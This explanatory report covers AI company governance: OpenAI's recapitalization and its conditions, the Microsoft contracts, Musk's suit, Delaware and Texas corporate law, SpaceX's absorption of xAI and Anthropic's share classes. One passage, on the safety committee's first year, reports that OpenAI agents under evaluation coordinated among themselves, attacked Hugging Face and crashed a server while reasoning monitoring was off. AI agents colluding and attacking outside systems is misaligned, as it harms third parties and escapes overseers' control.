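Investors had made much of their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which would reportedly shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, put the amount OpenAI might have had to repay at $26.6 billion. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion as the recapitalization closed.

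In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the old structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests" and that many potential investors had declined to invest as a result. The investors who did commit wanted changes soon. This is unusually direct evidence that limits on investors can cost a developer capital. But it comes from a company asking an official not to block its plan, and the lawyers did not name the investors or say how much they would have invested.

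Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete, thought the caps did not really hinder fundraising, since they let investors earn 100 times their investment. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the change in order to escape its mission. His argument depends on the caps that applied to later investors, which OpenAI had said it expected to set lower. Ignoring dilution, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $300 billion would reach a hundredfold cap when OpenAI was worth $30 trillion, and a fivefold cap at $1.5 trillion. Obsolete adds that investors would hardly have fought to remove caps they never expected to reach.

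### The first plan and the reversal of May 2025

Under OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business and mainly given out grants. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, after news of the plan got out.

The campaign Not For Private Gain urged both attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan, and former employees argued in a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit that nonprofit control was a fundamental safeguard. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, but OpenAI dismissed the offer as a sham. In April a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets valued, and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI.

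On May 5, 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI argued that the petition challenged a plan that no longer existed.

The reversal still left much to negotiate. Under the plan in the letter, the company's directors would have only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general wrote to the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement. The October agreements added a rule putting the mission first in safety decisions.

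### Why the attorneys general could object

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business and had a claim to any profits above the caps. If it gave up these assets for too little, investors would gain at the charity's expense. A charity has no owners to object to such a deal, but an attorney general can go to court to prevent it.

In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." Attorney General Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to assess the recapitalization. California's charity supervision law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI's lawyers did not concede the extent of California's authority, but chose not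 to argue the point during the negotiations.

Neither official formally approved the recapitalization. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding agreeing not to object. His promise depended on whether what OpenAI had told him was accurate, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

The memorandum gives California a role that the law on public benefit corporations does not. Bonta can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. But the agreement sets no fines and gives the public no right to enforce it.

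Obsolete argues that the outcome was as much political as legal, because both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI is powerful, with lobbyists who have deep ties to California politics. OpenAI executives had reportedly told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Altman later wrote that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The memorandum's first condition keeps the headquarters in California, which helps the state but does little to protect a charity meant to benefit all of humanity.

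### What OpenAI agreed to

The conditions in the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI are much the same as Delaware's. Both sets depend on a special class of shares, called Class N, that the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, holds.

As long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, though the memorandum does not say this power is exclusive. The foundation must approve any sale of the company, any change to the mission and most new kinds of shares that would vote for directors. The memorandum has no supermajority override like the one Anthropic's investors have. However, the foundation's board may give up the Class N shares.

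On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. For example, if a six-month delay for more testing would cost $3 billion in revenue, they could not count that as a loss to stockholders, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh it against the danger.

Directors could still count lost revenue as a loss to the mission. OpenAI told Bonta that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable purpose might control AGI. A director who believes this could favor a quick release because the revenue would keep OpenAI ahead. The rule therefore mainly restricts directors' motives, which are hard to prove. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security matters.

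The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most concrete power. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models and can order precautions or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a company director but can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the board's papers. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker.

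In October 2025 the foundation and the company had almost the same directors. Kolter was the only director who served on just the foundation's board, and the memorandum required a second such director within a year. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. Most of the company's directors must be independent. Employees and managers do not qualify as independent, but the company's board otherwise decides who does.

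The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. The office can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. The office cannot veto the proposal, so it would have to use the 21 days to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit.

Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet state officials twice a year, and senior company managers must be available to meet them every quarter. The company must publish a report on its mission at least annually, whereas Delaware law requires only a report to stockholders every two years. The company must also give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

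### The end of the caps

The recapitalization gave the foundation about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation will get more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years, according to Obsolete, but OpenAI did not disclose how many.

The foundation exchanged a claim on profits above a very high level for a share of all profits. The comparison below assumes that the capped claims of investors and employees would have totaled $2 trillion. It leaves out the foundation's own capped stake and the extra shares it may receive.

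| Total paid to all owners | Foundation's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | About $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI does well, but much worse off if it does extraordinarily well, the case OpenAI designed its profit caps for. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Obsolete cites, called the change the greatest theft in human history. He thought the foundation was entitled to 20% to 40% of the company for its control of the business alone, not counting its claim to profits above the caps.

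OpenAI argues that the foundation can use the money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks. By December 2026 the foundation had $167 billion and had become the largest US charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of its wealth seems to depend on OpenAI's share price, which gives the foundation's directors a charitable reason to want the company to make money.

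### New terms with Microsoft

Microsoft had no votes, but its contract gave it the power to block the restructuring, according to Obsolete. It agreed in return for its stake and a new contract with better terms, which OpenAI (2025) announced on the day the recapitalization closed. Fortune reports that the new contract also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from 2019.

The two companies revised the contract again in April 2026, as OpenAI (2026) announced.

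| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | OpenAI's payments no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Excluded AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| New computing capacity | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No such right, but OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion more of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
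| Sale of OpenAI's models through other clouds | Microsoft had exclusive rights to the service for outside software | The same, until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share until 2030, up to a total cap |

The October contract weakened the board's power to keep AGI from Microsoft. An outside panel now had to agree that OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft would keep its license to the models either way. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI.

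OpenAI gained more freedom to choose its hardware and its customers. It no longer had to offer Microsoft each new computing contract first, and it could release models for public download if they met certain capability criteria. The $250 billion purchase still ties much of its spending to Microsoft, and new products normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud, which could complicate a limited release on another service.

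Competition for OpenAI's business probably drove the April changes more than the attorneys general did. According to Quartz (2026), the Financial Times had reported that Microsoft was considering a lawsuit over a $50 billion cloud agreement between OpenAI and Amazon. OpenAI, which had removed the cap on its investors' returns, added a cap on its payments to Microsoft, its largest outside investor. The revenue share stayed at 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, but the companies did not disclose the amount of the new cap.

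### The safety committee's first year

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had made two formal requests to delay models and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He recalled no resistance from the company. The testimony shows that the committee uses its power, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. If the delays cost the company little, its compliance would not show how it would respond to a request for an expensive one.

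That summer, during a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented the attack. On June 27, staff traced suspicious behavior by the agents to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to halt it. The company resumed its tests on July 7, three days after agents crashed an internal server. Its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

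The models had not been released, so the committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack. Its broader right to approve safety decisions might have covered the tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract. It is also not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

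Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with each condition in September 2026.

| Condition | Assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation can appoint and remove directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
| Committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the charter, but the attack raises doubts about practice |
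| Company supports the foundation with staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for overseeing the company |
| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several run businesses that are OpenAI customers or have interests in the industry |
| Notice to officials and regular meetings | Presumed compliant | No known breach |

The assessment comes from opponents of the restructuring, including lawyers at the group that uncovered xAI's change of status. They credited OpenAI where it had complied, and several of their doubts reflect missing information rather than known breaches. The lack of staff looks like the most serious problem, because it leaves part-time directors dependent on company employees to tell them what is going wrong, as OpenAI's board was in 2023.

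### Two boards with nearly the same members

In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board. He is an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He also advises the US government's AI testing center, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI.

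Christiano gives the committee expertise that Anthropic's trust has lacked since he left it, but he changes the balance of votes very little. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. If the foundation had to decide whether to dismiss the company's directors, those nine would be voting on themselves and their colleagues.

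Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in October 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 was at least an attempt to do so, though it failed, and Kolter's trial testimony about delays came after Weissman spoke. But at the same trial, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That is close to Weissman's view, even though the agreements give the foundation's committee the final say.

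Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, is less dismissive of the conditions. She told Stokel-Walker that they protect the mission better than the first plan would have, but that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little. She said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

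Jennings said the agreement required "primacy for safety and security," and Taylor called it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. On paper they have a good case. Anthropic's directors, by comparison, must balance its mission with profit even in safety decisions, and its investors and founders can together override its trust. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, also thought the outcome was better than he had expected, because the foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce, so even a director who sits on both the foundation's and the company's boards could face a state lawsuit for putting the company's profits first.

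### Musk's suit and California's

Musk's lawsuit was another possible check on the recapitalization, since he had asked the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. In January 2026, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Her ruling quoted a private note in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that he could not say "we are committed to the non-profit," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

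On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors did not consider whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its duties. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

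The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI but did not settle whether the recapitalization was fair. It also left the attorneys general as the main people who could enforce the mission in court. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of California civic groups, asked Bonta to reopen his agreement, order an independent valuation of the foundation's assets and check whether its board was independent enough. The coalition cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives about possible directors.

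Six months later, on November 16, 2026, Bonta did sue OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). California could make both accusations against a company that is not controlled by a nonprofit.

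Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A year earlier he had said that his agreement ensured safety would come first. If he proves his case, he will have shown that the conditions did not change how the company made some of its most important safety decisions. The state might find that ordinary laws against nuisance and deception are easier to enforce than a rule about what directors may consider.

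### Plans to list the shares

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion. It had not decided when to list and said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees it aimed to list by 2027, according to the investment research site Sacra.

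The recapitalization made a public listing practical by giving investors ordinary shares. An analyst quoted by O'Brien saw few other sources for the capital OpenAI needs. The foundation would keep control after a listing because it would still hold its Class N shares. A listing would force OpenAI to publish more about its finances and governance, which would partly address Aprill's complaint.

New investors may press for changes before they buy, as earlier ones did. If OpenAI wanted to weaken the Class N rights, the foundation would have to consent and give Bonta's office 21 days' notice. The committee's right to approve safety decisions is less protected because it comes from a contract between the foundation and the company. The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the two boards could agree on the change without the state's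 permission.

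## State company law and founder-controlled AI firms, 2024 to 2026

A foundation controls OpenAI, and state officials oversee the foundation. Some other AI developers have neither safeguard, so ordinary company law largely determines who can overrule whom. Between 2024 and 2026, Delaware made it easier for a board to agree to give a chosen stockholder power over company decisions, and Texas let companies restrict stockholders' lawsuits and proposals. Founders gain most from such laws when they also hold most of the votes, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026. These arrangements free a founder from investor control without committing the founder to any public purpose.

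### Delaware's contracts with a chosen stockholder

In February 2024, a Delaware judge struck down the vetoes that Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, held as a stockholder. Section 141 of the Delaware Code lets a charter take decisions away from the board, but the bank had used a contract instead. Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the judgment cast doubt on thousands of agreements that gave founders and influential investors control of certain board decisions.

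The Delaware General Assembly responded within five months with *Senate Bill No. 313*. The bill added section 122(18), which lets a company make contracts of this kind with any current or future stockholder. The company can promise not to do something, to do it only with the consent of a named person or body, or to ensure that its directors act in a certain way. The board decides what the company must get in return, which can be as little as the stockholder's promise to do or not do something. The section does not require a stockholder vote.

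Suppose an investor buys 5% of an AI developer's shares and asks for the right to veto any delay of more than three months in releasing a finished model. With 5% of the votes, the investor could not elect a director, but section 122(18) lets the board grant the veto, subject to its fiduciary duties.

The charter overrides such contracts where they conflict. Under the section, however, a contract term does not contradict the charter merely because the charter empowers the board to take the action that the term restricts. A charter clause stating that the board may delay any model would therefore probably not block the investor's veto, but a clause forbidding contracts that give a stockholder a veto over releases or delays probably would.

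Contracts are also harder for outsiders to see. Anyone can get a company's charter from the state, as Zach Stein-Perlman did with Anthropic's, but a private company usually doesn't have to disclose a stockholder agreement.

The section can be used to protect a company's mission as well as an investor's interests, because the company can agree to require consent from a body that is not a stockholder. For example, a developer could promise a charity that owns one share that it will not release a model without approval from an outside safety panel. The contract that gives the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee its right of approval looks like an agreement of this type. The weakness of such a contract is that the charity and the company could later agree to cancel it.

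Some legislators and academics objected that Delaware was acting too fast while the Moelis case could still be appealed, according to Mondaq's *Stockholder Agreements, Moelis and the Latest DGCL Amendments*. The new law took effect in August 2024 and also covered older contracts, except those already in litigation.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis judgment in January 2026 without deciding whether the vetoes were valid. It ruled that the pension fund behind the suit had sued too late, nearly ten years after the signing, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The justices called the terms voidable, so they stand until someone successfully challenges them. A stockholder who objects to an investor's veto therefore has to sue early, perhaps years before the investor uses it.

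### Delaware's 2025 act on controlling stockholders

Delaware's next change, the General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), rewrote section 144 of the Delaware Code to protect deals between a company and its controlling stockholder from challenge if the company follows certain procedures. The legislature passed the bill in twelve days, and the governor signed it on March 25, 2025, the day it cleared the House, according to Plural Policy's *SB 21* (2025).

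In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the dating company Match Group, that a controlling stockholder needed approval from both independent directors and the remaining stockholders to avoid close review by a court. Under the new section 144, either approval is enough, unless the controlling stockholder is buying out everyone else.

Suppose a founder with 60% of an AI developer's votes also owns a chip company, and the developer agrees to buy $5 billion of chips from that company. If an informed committee of disinterested directors approves the purchase in good faith, other stockholders can't get damages or have a court undo it, even if the founder's votes elected those directors.

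The act also narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. A stockholder who cannot elect most of the board now qualifies only if it has at least a third of the votes and managerial power over the company. A cloud company with 30% of a developer's votes would normally fall outside the definition.

A stockholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the act in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase from its controlling stockholder. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the courts' powers and eliminated existing claims, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the act in February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

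Musk had already moved companies out of Delaware, and fear of losing more to other states probably influenced these changes. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* links the court's narrow ruling in Moelis to the same concern.

### What Texas changed in 2025

Musk moved the legal homes of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his Tesla pay package. Governor Greg Abbott cited that dispute as a catalyst for the state's reforms, according to Dykema's *Corporate Law Overhaul*. Texas then passed *S.B. No. 29*, which covers lawsuits and records, and *S.B. No. 1057*, which covers stockholder proposals.

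| Subject | Texas rule for listed companies |
|---|---|
| Claims against directors | The law presumes that directors acted properly. A stockholder must rebut that presumption and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law |
| Suits on the company's behalf | The company may require plaintiffs to hold up to 3% of its shares |
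| Stockholder proposals | The company may require a minimum holding for six months and an effort to solicit holders of 67% of the votes |
| Records | Stockholders generally cannot demand emails or text messages, or any records in connection with a pending suit against the company |
| Courts | The company may choose which Texas court hears internal disputes and rule out a jury |

The rule on claims applies automatically to listed companies and covers deals in which a director has a personal interest. It protects both cautious and reckless directors. If directors postponed a model at a cost of $3 billion, an investor who sued would have to prove something like fraud to win, and so would a stockholder who thought the directors had released a dangerous model.

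The rule on records could make such a case harder to prepare. Warnings from safety staff are likely to be in emails and chat messages, which a stockholder normally could not inspect before suing. The stockholder could still seek documents once a suit is under way, but would first need enough evidence and enough shares to bring one.

By late March 2026 a federal district court had upheld the statute that allows minimum holdings, according to *Derivative Suits* (2026).

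### SpaceX after the xAI merger

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, ten months after xAI had acquired the social network X. Musk controlled all three companies. xAI had already dropped its benefit corporation status, and SpaceX's description of its new charter includes no provision making anyone responsible for protecting a mission.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing its shares, describes three classes of stock. Class A shares, which the public bought, have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Class C shares have no votes, and SpaceX planned to have none outstanding after the listing.

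Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Class B holders can also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which gives them five of the eight seats. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds 91.6% of them, so no one can remove him without his agreement.

Musk could sell most of his stake and keep this protection. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so he needs only slightly more than that, less than 4% of all SpaceX shares, to outvote them within the class. He would lose his majority of the company's total votes but could still choose five of the eight directors. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold, but not when passed to family members, so control could also outlast him.

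About a fifth of SpaceX's votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. The board granted him roughly 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares in 2026, and he can vote all of them before they vest. Most vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. The rest depend partly on building enormous data centers away from Earth. Without these shares, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

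SpaceX's charter also denies Class A holders a separate vote on changes that harm their class. Texas law normally gives a class of shares this vote, as Delaware law does, but a Texas company can opt out. Musk can therefore approve such a change with his own votes.

### Limits on suits and proposals at SpaceX

SpaceX adopted the 3% ownership minimum for suits on the company's behalf. Delaware law sets no such minimum. At the offering price of $135 a share, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion. Stockholders can combine their holdings, but few groups could reach that sum. Among the directors and senior executives, only Musk and Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm's funds held almost 4%, had enough shares.

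| Company | Minimum holding for a suit on the company's behalf |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Any shares owned when the disputed decision was made |
| Listed Delaware PBC, for a suit over the balancing duty | The lesser of 2% of the shares or $2 million in shares |
| SpaceX | 3% of the shares, about $53 billion at the offering price |

SpaceX requires its stockholders to take internal disputes to the Texas Business Court, without a jury, and bars them from bringing class actions. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration. SpaceX also applies these rules to claims under federal securities law, but acknowledges that its legal position is untested.

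SpaceX's filing gives two different ownership thresholds for stockholder proposals. In the risk section, the threshold is a 3% holding, worth $53 billion, while in the description of the bylaws it is either 3% or $1 million in shares. The law firm Haynes Boone reads the Texas statute as requiring the lesser amount. If the bylaws follow the statute, a holder with $1 million in shares would own enough to make a proposal, but would also have to solicit holders of 67% of the votes. Everyone other than Musk holds less than 18% combined, so the holder would have to solicit Musk, who could vote the proposal down alone.

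Investors still bought shares despite these limits. The listing raised about $85.7 billion before costs, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX's June 2026 report to the securities regulator lists expanding its AI computing infrastructure as one of the main uses of the money. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

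SpaceX's share sale shows that a founder can raise a great deal for AI while giving investors almost no power, though the company might have got a higher price for shares with more influence. Buyers were also paying for a rocket business and for Starlink, the satellite internet service that brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue in 2025. An AI developer without such businesses might have less success on the same terms.

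### Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

Two people involved in OpenAI's November 2023 crisis later founded companies. Mira Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, started Thinking Machines Lab. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and the investor Daniel Gross. Murati and Sutskever had seen a board charged with protecting OpenAI's mission give way to staff and investors. Neither new company announced a comparable body to protect its own mission.

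Murati reportedly has a vote on her company's board that outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law allows a charter to give one director more votes than another. If four other directors had one vote each and Murati had five, she would win every vote 5–4, even if investors had chosen all four. Extra board votes count only in board decisions, whereas extra votes per share help elect the directors. A founder with only the extra board votes would lose that power if stockholders removed her as a director, so her control is secure only if she also controls enough shares or has a protected seat.

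Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, before it had released a product. The investors evidently accepted the terms, at a time when few people had Murati's experience and many funds wanted to back those who did.

Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that it would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling anything. The company has no customers demanding faster work and no release dates to meet, which may protect its research better than a voting rule would. But this protection ends if the founders change the plan or the money runs out. No outside body is known to have the power to stop the company from launching a commercial model or selling itself to a larger company.

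### The case for founder control, and what it leaves out

Supporters of unequal voting rights usually argue that they let founders pursue a longer-term vision, as Fortune (2026) noted in reporting SpaceX's plans. For AI developers, another argument is that founders can act quickly. Musk could combine an AI company that needed a lot of cash with a satellite business without having to win over a hostile stockholder. A founder with the same power could also stop a training run the day a serious danger appeared. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, staff, investors and directors spent five days fighting over control. When a company has one clear decision-maker, outsiders at least know whom to hold responsible.

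The xAI merger also illustrates the objection, because Musk controlled both companies and SpaceX's other owners took on a share of the AI losses. SpaceX's charter lets him run competing businesses and send new opportunities to them. SpaceX warns investors in its filing that his interests may conflict with theirs and that the company depends heavily on him.

Suppose SpaceX's safety staff found that a new model could help people make weapons, and five directors voted to delay its release against Musk's wishes. Musk could replace the Class B directors among them by written consent, without calling a meeting, and the others with his majority of the total vote. If Musk wanted to wait, investors could not force a release. Whether this structure makes the company safer therefore depends on how cautious Musk is, and he may change his mind or leave the shares to someone else.

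Some checks would remain outside the company. Employees can quit, lenders and suppliers can refuse new business, and public officials can sue under ordinary laws. Advocacy groups are suing two SpaceX companies in California and did not need to own shares to do so. But most of these checks take effect after a decision is made, whereas a guardian with a veto can stop a release beforehand.

A developer could combine the two approaches, using founders' votes to limit investors' control and a guardian to restrain the founders. Anthropic already had its trust when it began preparing to give its founders extra votes before its own listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

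## Anthropic's public offering and its five share classes, late 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. Seven co-founders hold a bare majority of the votes on most stockholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which serves as a mission guardian, elects most of the directors. As long as the founders agree, outside stockholders cannot win a vote or fill a board seat against their wishes. Investors still paid about $81 billion for the shares, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record.

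### What each class carries

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust, which owns the only share | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
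| F | The founders' company, which owns the only share | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

Anthropic calls this a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" in its registration statement. The general vote covers stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% voting share to the trust's board majority, because the two apply to different votes.

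Investors lost the board seat that Yasmin Razavi had held for them. Under the previous charter, as loops described it, common stockholders elected two other directors. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders can choose every director not chosen by the trust.

The founders own the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Popular AI lists its members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not a member, but that Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

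The company's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of all Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. They carry no votes while the fund keeps them, but they would generally become Class A shares if the fund sold them to an outsider.

### If every outside holder opposes the founders

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, which makes about 1.68 billion in all. Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading implies roughly 18 billion shares in total. At least a third of those are non-voting, counting the stakes of Amazon and Google, the Public Benefit Fund and the shares that other partners bought at the listing. That leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares, of which the founders hold around 14%.

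| Situation | Founders' votes from Class F | Founders' votes from Class A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Class F did not exist | – | 14% | 86% |
| With Class F | 50.1% | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| After the founders give away 80% of their stock | 50.1% | 1.4% | 48.5% |
| If Amazon instead sells its whole stake to the public | 50.1% | 5.7% | 44.2% |

The Class A figures are estimates, but the founders would win the votes in the last three rows whatever the exact numbers are. For example, if a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish the trust agreement, the proposal would fail by 57.1% to 42.9% even if every outside holder voted for it. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote."

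Selling more stock does not reduce the founders' majority either. New Class A shares, including any that Amazon or Google create by selling to outsiders, only divide the same 49.9% among more holders.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The gifts would cut the founders' combined stake from about 9% of the company to less than 2%, and would change their incentives more than their votes. If delaying a model lowered Anthropic's value by $10 billion, the founders would together lose about $930 million today but only about $190 million after the gifts. They would therefore lose less money if they put safety first, but also if they made a bad business decision, which is the problem Bebchuk and Kastiel see in controllers with small stakes.

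The founders could give away much more than they pledged and still keep control. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. Seven founders who did so would control the general vote with about 0.2% of the company's equity. With ordinary ten-vote shares, they would need more than 9.1%.

### When founders disagree or leave

A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the Class F share. With seven founders, that takes four. If no majority agrees, the Founder LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary stockholders. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% in favor. The LLC would then cast 70% of its votes in favor, and the proposal would pass with 70% of the total.

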